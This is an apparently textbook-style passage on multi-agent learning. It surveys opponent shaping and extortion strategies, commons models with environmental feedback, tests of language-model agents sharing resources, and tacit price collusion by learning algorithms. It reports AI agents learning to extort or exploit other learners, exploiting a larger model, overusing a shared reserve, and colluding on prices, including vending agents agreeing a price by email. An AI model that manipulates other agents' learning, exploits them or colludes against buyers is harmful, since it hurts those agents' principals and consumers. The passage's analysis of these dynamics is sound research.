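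When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the learner scored −1.54, which was better than the −1.99 the learner got against another ordinary learner.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) goes beyond one step of foresight by treating the rival's whole period of learning as one long game. Each move in that game is a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma, after which the rival updates its strategy and the shaper chooses its own next one. The shaper's reward is its total over 100 such moves. It can be trained by trial and error, without differentiating through the rival's update. The method, M-FOS, scored −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which scored −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then switched back and forth between defecting and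 something close to *extortion*.

William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies in 2012. With the payoffs used earlier in this reference (3, 5, 0 and 1), one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. A partner that always defects against it ends up with 1 a round. A partner that always cooperates gets 1.91, while the extortioner gets 3.73. Cooperating is the partner's best response, but the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times the partner's.

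Foerster and colleagues found that a LOLA agent gained nothing by anticipating another LOLA agent's update, and they took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA was hard to exploit. However, M-FOS later scored −0.73 against LOLA, while LOLA scored −2.09.

### When both agents shape

When two LOLA agents ride the tandem, each pushes harder, expecting the other to ease off. With the same step sizes, they settle at a combined force of 1.25 instead of 1, and each gets −0.31 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant, and prove for a slightly fuller version of the rule that both riders end up worse off at any step size. The likely cause, as *COLA* (2022) explains, is that each agent models the other as an ordinary learner when the other is also a shaper.

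Two agents that each try to shape the other's learning can both lose heavily. In a game of chicken where each driver scored −100 for a crash, Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. Newer methods have the same weakness. In a tournament run by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, M-FOS and another shaper drove straight, the paper's new agent refused to yield, and most of these encounters ended in crashes. Lee, Wang and colleagues suspect that M-FOS and the other shaper had learned mainly to exploit, because they had trained only against ordinary learners.

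Letcher and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. The number falls when the shaping term opposes the plain predictive update too strongly, and shrinks towards zero near a point where no agent has an incentive to move. Their agents still learned tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma and did better than LOLA in the tandem game.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why two arrogant learners cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Extortion gives its target a reason to cooperate more, so two extortioners push each other towards cooperation. But agents first have to learn extortion, and they need ordinary learners to practise on. In the paper's experiments, groups of only shapers remained in mutual defection, while mixed groups of shapers and ordinary learners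 reached cooperation.

LOLA gets both ingredients by accident, because it simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the other shaper's current strategy. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few learning steps, but with 20 steps the simulated learner moved too far from the real one, and both agents tried to extort each other and did badly.

### Shaping large models

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. *LOQA* (2024) and its successor, Advantage Alignment, instead work through the rival's estimates of how good each action is. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted Advantage Alignment to language models. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning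 makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγ · A₂ · (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

where A₂ is the rival's advantage, γ discounts the future and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the rival, and βγ is 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to +1, the total is −1 + 3 = +2, and training makes cooperation more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −4 and training discourages it. The agent learns to help a rival when things have been going well and to withhold help when they haven't, without anyone writing reciprocity into its instructions. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds one such term for every other agent.

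Piche and colleagues tested three games, including a prisoner's dilemma disguised by labelling the actions A and B, and a negotiation over coins in which the players could talk. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, several open models that started out fairly cooperative became greedy in all three games, and the greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated but punished greed, and a frozen copy held up against a new agent trained to play against it. A frozen model no longer calculates what its rival will learn, so it shapes the rival's learning only through the habits it acquired in training.

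### Learning and shaping within one episode

All these methods depend on a rival that updates its parameters between games. A model that adapts through its context can learn during a game, so other agents can influence it much faster.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this with small sequence models that took the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities. It had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it had. With this mix of partners, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two quite different training methods.

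Without the random strategies, the agents had no need to learn how to adapt, and they ended in mutual defection instead of cooperating. The same happened when the researchers told each agent who its partner was.

To find out why, they trained the stages separately. An agent that had practised only against random strategies learned to find a good response within a single game. When they froze this agent and trained a second one against it, the second learned to extort the first. In this version of the game, each agent got 1 a round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and under one training method the extortioner got about 1.25. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through changes to the other's weights. This matches Meulemans and colleagues' account, and it happened without special machinery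 for shaping or a separate class of ordinary learners.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the result should carry over to language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied data. I'm cautious about that because their networks were tiny and, with the more standard of the two training methods, some pairs of extortioners that had begun to cooperate went back to defecting.

### Does shaping help the rival or exploit it?

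The fairest comparison is with what the rival would have earned against another ordinary learner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) makes several such comparisons using gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. Its shaper, ShapeLLM, received a running tally of outcomes over five 20-round games. The rival updated its weights after each game, while the shaper updated its own only after all five. The table also includes earlier results for LOLA and M-FOS, which used the lower payoff scale.

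| Game and method | Shaper | Its rival | Rival against an ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Matching pennies, ShapeLLM | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.03 |
| Stag hunt, ShapeLLM | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.30 |

In a stag hunt, both hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but hunting hare is safer for a hunter who doubts the other. Ordinary learners settled on hare in 90% of runs. When one of the two was a shaper, an agent that steers what the other learns, it led both to the stag. Steering helped both agents because the stag was the best outcome for each. In matching pennies, steering could help only one of them, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

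In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depended on the shaper's objective. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the same method produced mutual cooperation, and the ordinary learner received a payoff of 2.86. A payment between the agents might have the same effect.

The victim scored 0.10 a round, but would have earned at least 1 by always defecting instead of learning. It was a small model that chose one-word actions without a chance to reason first. A stronger model might notice what was happening, but nobody has shown this yet.

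Meulemans and colleagues tested shaping in a game where two agents harvest apples that grow faster if someone cleans a river. Their shaper led ordinary learners to do more than their share of the cleaning, yet those learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) also reports that shaping tended to produce more prosocial results than ordinary learning in its simulated worlds, but warns that people could misuse the technique.

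### What a shaper has to know

The original LOLA rule needs the rival's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which a competitor is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from the rival's observed actions. They tested this in a game where agents collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. LOLA agents with full access took their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from collecting coins indiscriminately.

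Later methods need less information during play, but more preparation.

| Method | What it uses about the rival during play | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters or an estimate of them, payoffs, learning rule | Nothing |
| M-FOS | Current strategy in small games, past play in larger ones | Practice against learners |
| Advantage Alignment | Whatever an ordinary player can see | Training with access to the others' advantages |
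| Weis and colleagues' agents | Moves so far in the game | Practice against varied partners |
| DUOS | Past moves | Practice against simulated learners, copies and fixed strategies |

DUOS is the new agent in Lee and colleagues' tournament. After each 20-round match, a trained network reads DUOS's own record of play and decides how to change its strategy. When DUOS played an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both at first cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated 93% of the time and DUOS only 16%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy from the first match, the learner cooperated just 14% of the time. This is unusually direct evidence of shaping, because it shows that the learner was responding to how DUOS changed over time and not just to its final strategy.

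Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds. However, each copy was rewarded during training with the average of both copies' payoffs, so the designers had already aligned their incentives. In the coin game, DUOS behaved like an ordinary learner and did not shape the other agent's learning, probably because the form of its rule was too restrictive.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes an agent that tries to influence a rival's beliefs rather than its parameters. In games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how well the agent could estimate the value of a situation.

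Every shaping method requires a rival that learns from the encounter. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when a learner updates on a batch of games, the effect of a single action on the update shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the batch. One trading partner would therefore find it very hard to shape the weights of a commercial language model that its developer retrains occasionally on data from millions of users. The partner could influence the model much more easily through its context, where the partner may supply half the text. An operator could protect an agent by fixing its strategy before a negotiation starts. In the tandem example, a rival that holds its force at 0.5 turns the shaper's push into a loss, but it also can't adjust if the other rider has a good reason to change pace.

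## Payoffs that change as agents use what they share

An agent's payoffs can change even when its strategy is fixed. In matching pennies, a player's incentive changed because the other player changed its behaviour, while the payoff table stayed the same. When agents fish the same lake or draw on the same battery, the table changes too, because what they take today affects the payoff of each action tomorrow. Researchers call this *environmental feedback*. Its best-known result is the *tragedy of the commons*, in which users ruin a resource they all need by each maximising their own payoff.

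### A payoff table with two ends

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, put the loop into two equations. They describe the resource by a number n, which is 0 when it is depleted and 1 when it is full, and they give each end its own payoffs. Cooperating means using the resource with restraint. In their main example, a full resource produces the usual prisoner's dilemma, and a depleted one swaps its two rows:

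| | Full, other cooperates | Full, other defects | Depleted, other cooperates | Depleted, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Between the two ends, payoffs are a weighted average, with weight n on the full resource. Halfway, at n = 0.5, cooperating and defecting pay the same. If x is the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random, the incentive to cooperate is

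(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

which is positive below the halfway point and negative above it. The share of cooperators follows the replicator equation, and the resource has an equation of its own:

ε · dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(−1 + (1 + θ)x)

Here θ (theta) is the rate at which cooperators restore the resource, divided by the rate at which defectors degrade it. If θ is 2, the last bracket becomes 3x − 1, so the resource recovers when more than a third of the population cooperates. If θ is 1/2, more than two thirds must cooperate. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1. When ε (epsilon) is small, behaviour changes quickly compared with the resource.

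### One turn of the cycle

Suppose θ is 2, ε is 1, a third of the population cooperates and the resource is at 0.9. The system then goes through four stages and returns to its starting state.

| Stage | Share of cooperators | State of the resource | Incentive to cooperate | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 0.33 | 0.90 | −1.07 | Defection spreads |
| Depletion | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | The resource keeps falling |
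| Scarcity | 0.33 | 0.10 | +1.07 | Cooperation spreads |
| Restoration | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0 | The resource keeps recovering |

When the resource is plentiful, defecting is more rewarding, so cooperators almost disappear and the resource runs down. Once it drops below 0.5, cooperating becomes more rewarding, but the resource keeps declining until cooperators make up a third of the population. By the time it is back at 0.5, more than 80% are cooperating, and they restore it well past that level, although defecting is now more rewarding again. The quantity n(1 − n)x(1 − x)/(1 + x)² stays at 0.01125 throughout, so the population and the resource go round a closed loop forever, much as the two players in matching pennies do.

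The cycle depends on the assumption that scarcity rewards restraint. This is plausible in some settings, such as Weitz and colleagues' example of vaccination, where outbreaks among unvaccinated people change the incentive to vaccinate. It is much less obvious for a lake with few fish left, where a boat that stays in harbour may leave the last fish to the others.

### Cycles, collapse or a steady state

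Weitz and colleagues therefore also let the payoffs in the depleted state take any values, while defecting still pays in the full one. The long-run result depends mainly on what pays when the resource is depleted:

| What pays when the resource is depleted | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Defecting, whatever the others do | Collapse |
| Cooperating, but only if the others cooperate | Collapse, even from a full resource |
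| Cooperating, but only if the others defect | A steady state, or a depleted resource with some cooperators left |
| Cooperating, whatever the others do | Cycles or a steady state |

The second row shows that agents may not restrain themselves once a shortage begins, even though restraint is an equilibrium in the depleted state. They all learned to defect during the preceding period of plenty, and none of them gains by being the first to stop. This model avoids collapse only if an agent gains from cooperating in a depleted state even when the others defect, and even that is not always enough.

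In the last row, whether the system cycles or settles into a steady state depends on four incentives. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, call them the incentives to lead or follow a gold rush and to lead or follow an environmental movement. Leading a gold rush means being the first to defect when the resource is full, and leading an environmental movement means being the first to cooperate when it is depleted. Followers make the same switch after everyone else has. The table gives the incentives in two of Weitz and colleagues' numerical examples.

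| Incentive | Example with cycles | Example that settles |
|---|---|---|
| Lead a gold rush | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Follow a gold rush | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Lead an environmental movement | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Follow an environmental movement | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Product of the two incentives to follow | 0.375 | 1.50 |
| Product of the two incentives to lead | 0.125 | 2.85 |

If the product for followers is larger, the swings widen, and the system spends longer and longer near each extreme before it jumps to the next. This happens because a strong incentive to follow makes a switch speed up as more agents join it, so the population overshoots. If the product for leaders is larger, the swings shrink to a steady state, because a strong incentive to lead makes some agents change course early and correct the resource before it reaches an extreme. In the example with closed loops, both products are 2, so the swings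 neither grow nor shrink.

### Why speed matters in one model and not in the other

Weitz and colleagues varied ε, the speed of environmental change relative to behavioural change, from 0.1 to 10 and always got the same kind of outcome. But Tilman and colleagues find that cycles occur only if the environment changes slowly enough compared with behaviour. The two models differ in how the environment changes by itself.

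In Tilman and colleagues' model, a resource regrows or a pollutant decays without anyone's help. For a pollutant the equation is

dn/dt = εα(x − n)

where n measures how clean the environment is, x is the share of low emitters and α is the rate of decay. If the environment becomes slightly cleaner than the current emitters can sustain, it drifts back, at a speed that depends on ε. This drift damps the swings, while the agents' tendency to follow one another amplifies them. Call the rate of amplification a. Small swings grow if a is greater than εα and die out if it is smaller. In one of their simulations, α is 1 and the incentives are 2 and 1 to lead and follow a gold rush, and 1 and 3 to lead and follow an environmental movement. The equilibrium is then at x = n = 0.58, where a is about 0.065, so cycles need an ε below that value.

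In Weitz and colleagues' model, the resource changes only through what agents do. When exactly a third of them cooperate, it stays at its current level, so it doesn't drift back after a small disturbance. Nothing damps the swings, and whether they grow depends only on the sign of a. Changing ε alters their timing but not that sign. Tilman and colleagues recover this result as a special case of a broader model, in which every part of the environment tips from one state to the other at the same level of cooperation.

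Most real resources regrow or decay, so their version is usually the safer guide, and other models support it. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) gives each location its own resource and finds that oscillation gives way to equilibrium when resources update quickly enough. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, Wang and Fu (2020) describe a group project whose organiser adjusts the reward for contributing. Cooperation settles only if the reward adjusts faster than behaviour changes.

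In Tilman and colleagues' analysis, simple harvesting doesn't produce cycles. If profit depends only on the size of the stock and the harvester's effort, following is exactly as profitable as leading, and the population settles on a mix of high and low effort. This holds even if the price falls as the catch rises. Cycles can appear if a harvesting method becomes more efficient as more agents use it, for instance because they learn from one another. This effect might be strong among AI agents that share code, since they can copy a script that one of them has perfected with almost no work.

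These models assume that agents meet at random and do not remember one another. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another after its partner defects, and lets both evolve along with a renewable resource. Stable oscillations can still occur, so reciprocity alone does not prevent them. The analysis assumes that each pair finishes its repeated game long before strategies evolve, so it would poorly describe agents that revise their strategies after every encounter.

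### Scarcity in the Gathering game

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind found a case in which scarcity had the opposite effect from the one Weitz and colleagues assume. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), they trained two agents to collect apples in a small simulated world. Each apple gave a reward of 1 and grew back after a set number of time steps. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earned no direct reward, so an agent's only reason to do it was to have the apples to itself.

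After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful. If apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even agents that gave heavy weight to future rewards had no reason to attack.

Leibo and colleagues introduced the idea of a *sequential social dilemma* because nobody had programmed an action called "defect". In these games, cooperation and defection are whole policies that agents learn over many steps. To test for a dilemma, the researchers took policies trained in peaceful conditions and policies trained in harsh ones, played them against each other and recorded the average rewards in a two-by-two table. The game counts as a social dilemma if mutual cooperation brings higher rewards than mutual defection, being exploited or taking turns to exploit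 each other, and if agents still have a reason to defect out of greed or fear. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas.

The disagreement with Weitz and colleagues comes from how the resource renews itself. In Gathering, apples return on a schedule set by the researchers, however the agents behave. An agent that holds back therefore cannot end the scarcity, and a rival takes what it leaves. Scarcity only increases how much each agent loses to a rival.

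Agents that cared more about later rewards attacked more readily in this game, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Such patience helps to conserve a resource only if restraint now leaves more for later.

### GovSim and the incentive to overfish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a test for language models in which restraint does leave more for later. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. The test runs for 12 months, and other versions apply the same arithmetic to grazing land and river pollution.

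If the agents take 50 tons a month between them, the other 50 double and the lake is full again. Each agent then catches 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20. Even a selfish agent does badly by destroying a lake the others are managing well, since it would get 60 tons at once and nothing afterwards.

An agent can gain by overfishing on a smaller scale. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80. If all five agents then take only 6 tons each for one month, the lake returns to 100, and the agent that overfished ends the year with 126 tons while the others have 116. If the group instead keeps the stock at 80 by taking 8 tons each from then on, that agent ends with 108, less than it would have had by cooperating. Whether an agent gains by overfishing therefore depends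 on how the others respond, which they can decide in the discussion phase.

Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested, all now several generations old, never reached this level of strategy. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Many of the smaller models destroyed the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models being unable to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. Prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did improved survival, and letting them communicate reduced overuse by 21%.

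They also added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents after the groups had three months to establish a norm. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35. In some runs the newcomer took a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

### What newer models do

GovSim gives every agent the same right to harvest, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the formal right to take everything left in the shared pool. An agent benefits from restraint only if what it leaves in the pool is still there next month, and under this rule the other agents can't count on that.

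Agents that can make rules don't necessarily adopt the ones that would save them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write harvest laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest setting, harvesting could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that expelled someone but almost never passed them. An operator might reasonably prefer agents that are reluctant to expel members, even though this reluctance led to collapse in the simulation.

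Removing communication makes the problem harder, especially for identical agents. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting agents that play GovSim without talking. Agents told to predict the others and respond gained a total of 207. Agents told to work out a division of labour from the shared situation, and then take the part that matched their own public label, gained 400. The labels gave the copies a difference to act on, which the agents in the two-server example lacked.

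*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives the clearest test of when a shortage begins to matter, because it varied only how fast the shared reserve refilled. Four copies of one model each managed a household with its own battery and drew on the reserve at night. The reserve's capacity started at 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and it refilled fastest when half full. The agents could not communicate or see what others had taken. They were instructed to keep their own electricity supply going, but were also warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future capacity.

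Together the agents needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The table shows the *reserve gap*, the proportion by which the reserve fell short of the level at which it refills fastest, averaged over 24 rounds.

| Most the reserve could refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
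| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The reserve began to fail only when it could no longer refill as fast as the agents needed. In the last row, the reserve was essentially empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. Yet, ignoring wear on the reserve, the agents could have covered the shortfall by each giving up about 0.46 kWh of a nightly demand of 10 kWh.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain this, because the researchers calculated that purely self-interested households in the same system would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round's service at 95% of the current round's. At 90%, they would run it down about as far as the language models did. The models behaved like impatient households, but the similarity doesn't show why. They may have planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate. More reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no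 clear difference to the other two models.

The reserve did not become plentiful again either, because an empty reserve in this simulation doesn't refill by itself and the agents did not contribute enough to restart it. This outcome is closer to the collapse rows in Weitz and colleagues' model than to the oscillating row. The agents were mostly smaller, cheaper models with no memory of earlier withdrawals, so a frontier model that could exchange messages with its neighbours might well do better.

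### Which shared things behave like a fishery?

Whenever one agent's use of something shared lowers the payoff to others and the user bears only some of the harm, each agent has an incentive to take too much. The model's cycles and thresholds also require that today's use affect the resource in the future and that the resource recover at some known rate, so the full model does not apply to everything agents share.

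Bandwidth usually doesn't meet the first requirement. A network connection that is idle tonight has no extra capacity tomorrow, and congestion disappears soon after the traffic does, as it would in the job queue if the agents stopped flooding it. In Tilman and colleagues' terms, the environment changes so fast that it damps any cycle of this kind. Traffic can still oscillate, as it did on the two roads, but the cause is how strongly the learners react to yesterday's payoffs. A connection with a long backlog is closer to a fishery, because the backlog carries over.

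A prepaid budget for an online service carries over, but it doesn't regrow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives shared API credit, which pays for software to call such a service, as a purely digital case of the tragedy of the commons, in which agents that respect the limit soon lose out to agents that don't. That argument doesn't require a resource that regrows. However many agents cooperate, the credit returns only when somebody pays the bill. If the refill arrives on the first of the month regardless of how much the agents use, their situation is closer to Gathering than to GovSim, and scarcity towards the end of the month may make them grab more.

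Applying the model to data needs even more care, because copying a dataset leaves it intact. Agents can, however, degrade the quality of a shared collection by adding errors or duplicates that others then rely on. Agents that check and correct entries would be the cooperators. The model's predictions then depend on θ, the speed of correction relative to the speed of damage, which someone would have to measure for the particular collection.

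People's attention depends on both their time and their willingness to open the next message. They have the same number of hours each day, however many messages agents sent the day before. Their willingness can wear out, and may take weeks to return or never return. Only this willingness resembles a stock of fish, and its recovery rate could differ greatly between a hospital's reminders and a shop's advertisements.

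Customer trust in a marketplace seems to fit the model best. Dishonest sellers use it up, honest ones rebuild it, and all of them gain from it. Whether trust recovers depends on whether a seller gains by being among the first to act honestly when trust is low. If buyers can tell which sellers are honest, a seller that pays its refunds may gain most when trust is low, because it stands out. If they can't, that seller bears the cost of the refunds while its rivals share the benefit, and the model predicts that trust will collapse. Verified reviews could therefore change the outcome without changing how quickly trust recovers.

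Pricing agents can change their behaviour within minutes, while trust may take months to return. In Tilman and colleagues' model, such a difference in speed allows cycles when the incentives to follow are strong enough. The prediction depends on the recovery time, and "months" is a guess, but an operator could measure the rate by following repeat purchases after a known lapse in service. If recovery is very weak, stricter rules may come too late, since Wang and Fu report a model in which a resource with little capacity to grow stays depleted even after tough punishment has made everyone cooperate.

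## Price competition between learning algorithms and language models

Rival sellers can all gain by keeping prices high, much as fishing crews can all gain by limiting their catch, but the sellers' gain comes out of buyers' pockets. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement.

The vending agents that settled on $2.15 by email had an agreement, even though one of them broke it immediately. Antitrust law typically targets such agreements, but two programs that only watch each other's prices leave no messages for a court to read as evidence of one.

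A price can also be high by mistake, because the sellers haven't learned that they would earn more by cutting it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, therefore reserve "collusion" for high prices that rest on rewards and punishments. They point to an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which learning algorithms that chose how much to produce restricted output and so raised the price. The algorithms restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory of earlier rounds. An algorithm without memory can't punish a rival for what it did earlier, so those high prices probably came from a failure to learn. This matters in practice because a company would soon drop an algorithm that missed out on profit, but would have good reason to keep one that colluded well.

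Many later studies use a looser definition of collusion, which counts any price above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to. These studies report the prices buyers pay but don't always identify what keeps them high.

### The logit market

Most of these studies use the same simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues adapted from earlier economics. Each firm sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make. A product with price p has an appeal of e^(4(2 − p)), and buying nothing has an appeal of 1. Each option attracts a share of the potential buyers equal to its appeal divided by the total appeal of all the options. Economists call this *logit* demand. At a price of 2, a product is as appealing as buying nothing, and at 1.75 it is 2.7 times as appealing. A small price cut wins only some of the rivals' customers, unlike in the street of two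 vending machines, where the cheaper one sold every bottle.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four firms. If one owner controlled all four, the most profitable price would be 2.05. Each firm would then sell to 19% of potential buyers at a margin of 1.05, for a profit of 0.201. If the firms compete, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.33, and each firm earns 0.0815.

| Price that all four charge | Profit of each | Best price for one that moves alone | Its profit | Deviation gain |
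|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 0.201 | 1.60 | 0.355 | 0.154 |
| 1.60 | 0.143 | 1.41 | 0.164 | 0.021 |
| 1.41 | 0.100 | 1.35 | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| 1.33 | 0.0815 | 1.33 | 0.0815 | 0 |

At the monopoly price, one firm can raise its profit by three quarters by undercutting its rivals, whose profits each fall to about 0.10. If everyone follows it down to 1.60, the next cut gains only a seventh as much as the first, and at 1.33 a further cut gains nothing. The incentive to undercut shrinks because the firm earns a smaller margin on each extra customer, and because there are fewer customers left to win from rivals whose prices are already low.

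Higher prices are therefore harder to sustain. If all four firms play grim trigger with a punishment price of 1.33, keeping the price at 2.05 is worthwhile only if δ, the probability of another period, is at least 0.56. For a price of 1.60, the minimum δ is only 0.26. Sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still be patient enough to sustain a smaller increase.

To compare markets, Calvano and colleagues use the *collusion index*:

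Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn what they would under one-shot competition and 1 when they earn as much as a joint monopoly. Four firms charging 1.60 score (0.143 − 0.0815) / (0.201 − 0.0815), or 0.51. Because the index measures profit, it also falls when prices rise so far above 2.05 that customers leave, so a low score can mean that prices are either low or very high.

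### What Q-learning algorithms learned

The sellers in the 2020 experiments used Q-learning. Each kept a table with one row for every pair of prices that the two firms might have charged in the last period, and one column for every price it could charge next. An entry estimates all the profit that will follow from a choice, with later profit counting for less. After charging price a in situation s, the algorithm updates that entry:

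new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose both firms charged the two-firm monopoly price of 1.92 last period, and the entry for undercutting is 6. The algorithm undercuts and earns 0.41. If the highest entry for the situation that follows is 5, δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15, the new entry is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 4.75), or 5.87. When the rival has learned to respond to price cuts by cutting its own price, the entries for the situation after a cut are low, so the entry for undercutting keeps falling. The table contains no model of the rival or concept of a threat, and the rival's retaliation affects it only through this lower entry.

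Each algorithm usually chose the price with the highest entry, and otherwise picked one at random to gather information. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. The algorithms typically settled a little below the monopoly price and far above the competitive one, although they had no instructions to collude and no knowledge of the market. Collusion weakened as the number of firms grew but remained substantial with three or four.

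Learning was extremely slow because the algorithm updates one table entry at a time. With 15 possible prices, each firm's table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and each must be updated many times while the rival's behaviour is also changing. Sessions typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. At one price change a minute, half a million periods last almost a year. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few shops would pay for the trial and error involved.

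Learning algorithms do not generally collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* tested seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in every possible pair for ten million periods, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings that left out one unusual algorithm, 20 ended at competitive prices.

### Poor exploration, and a test for punishment

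The unusual algorithm, UCB, illustrates the main objection to this line of research, which is that high prices may not come from collusion. UCB estimates what each price earns, adds a bonus for prices it has seldom tried and picks the price with the highest total. Two UCB sellers stayed close to the highest price that buyers would accept. Yet UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't consider the rival's last price, so it cannot target a punishment at a rival that cuts its price. Lee summarises several studies that raise the same doubt about Q-learning. Abada and Lambin (2023), and den Boer and colleagues (2022), showed that prices can look collusive because the algorithms stopped exploring too soon. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm also learns what the prices it didn't choose would have earned.

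Sellers in a successful cartel pass up as much profit from undercutting each other as a pair of careless algorithms does, so the size of that profit can't show whether algorithms are colluding. The difference is in how a rival responds when one seller undercuts it. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the algorithms had finished learning, made one of them cut its price, and watched what both did next. The other algorithm cut its own price in return. Prices stayed low for a limited time, and then both firms gradually returned to their original prices.

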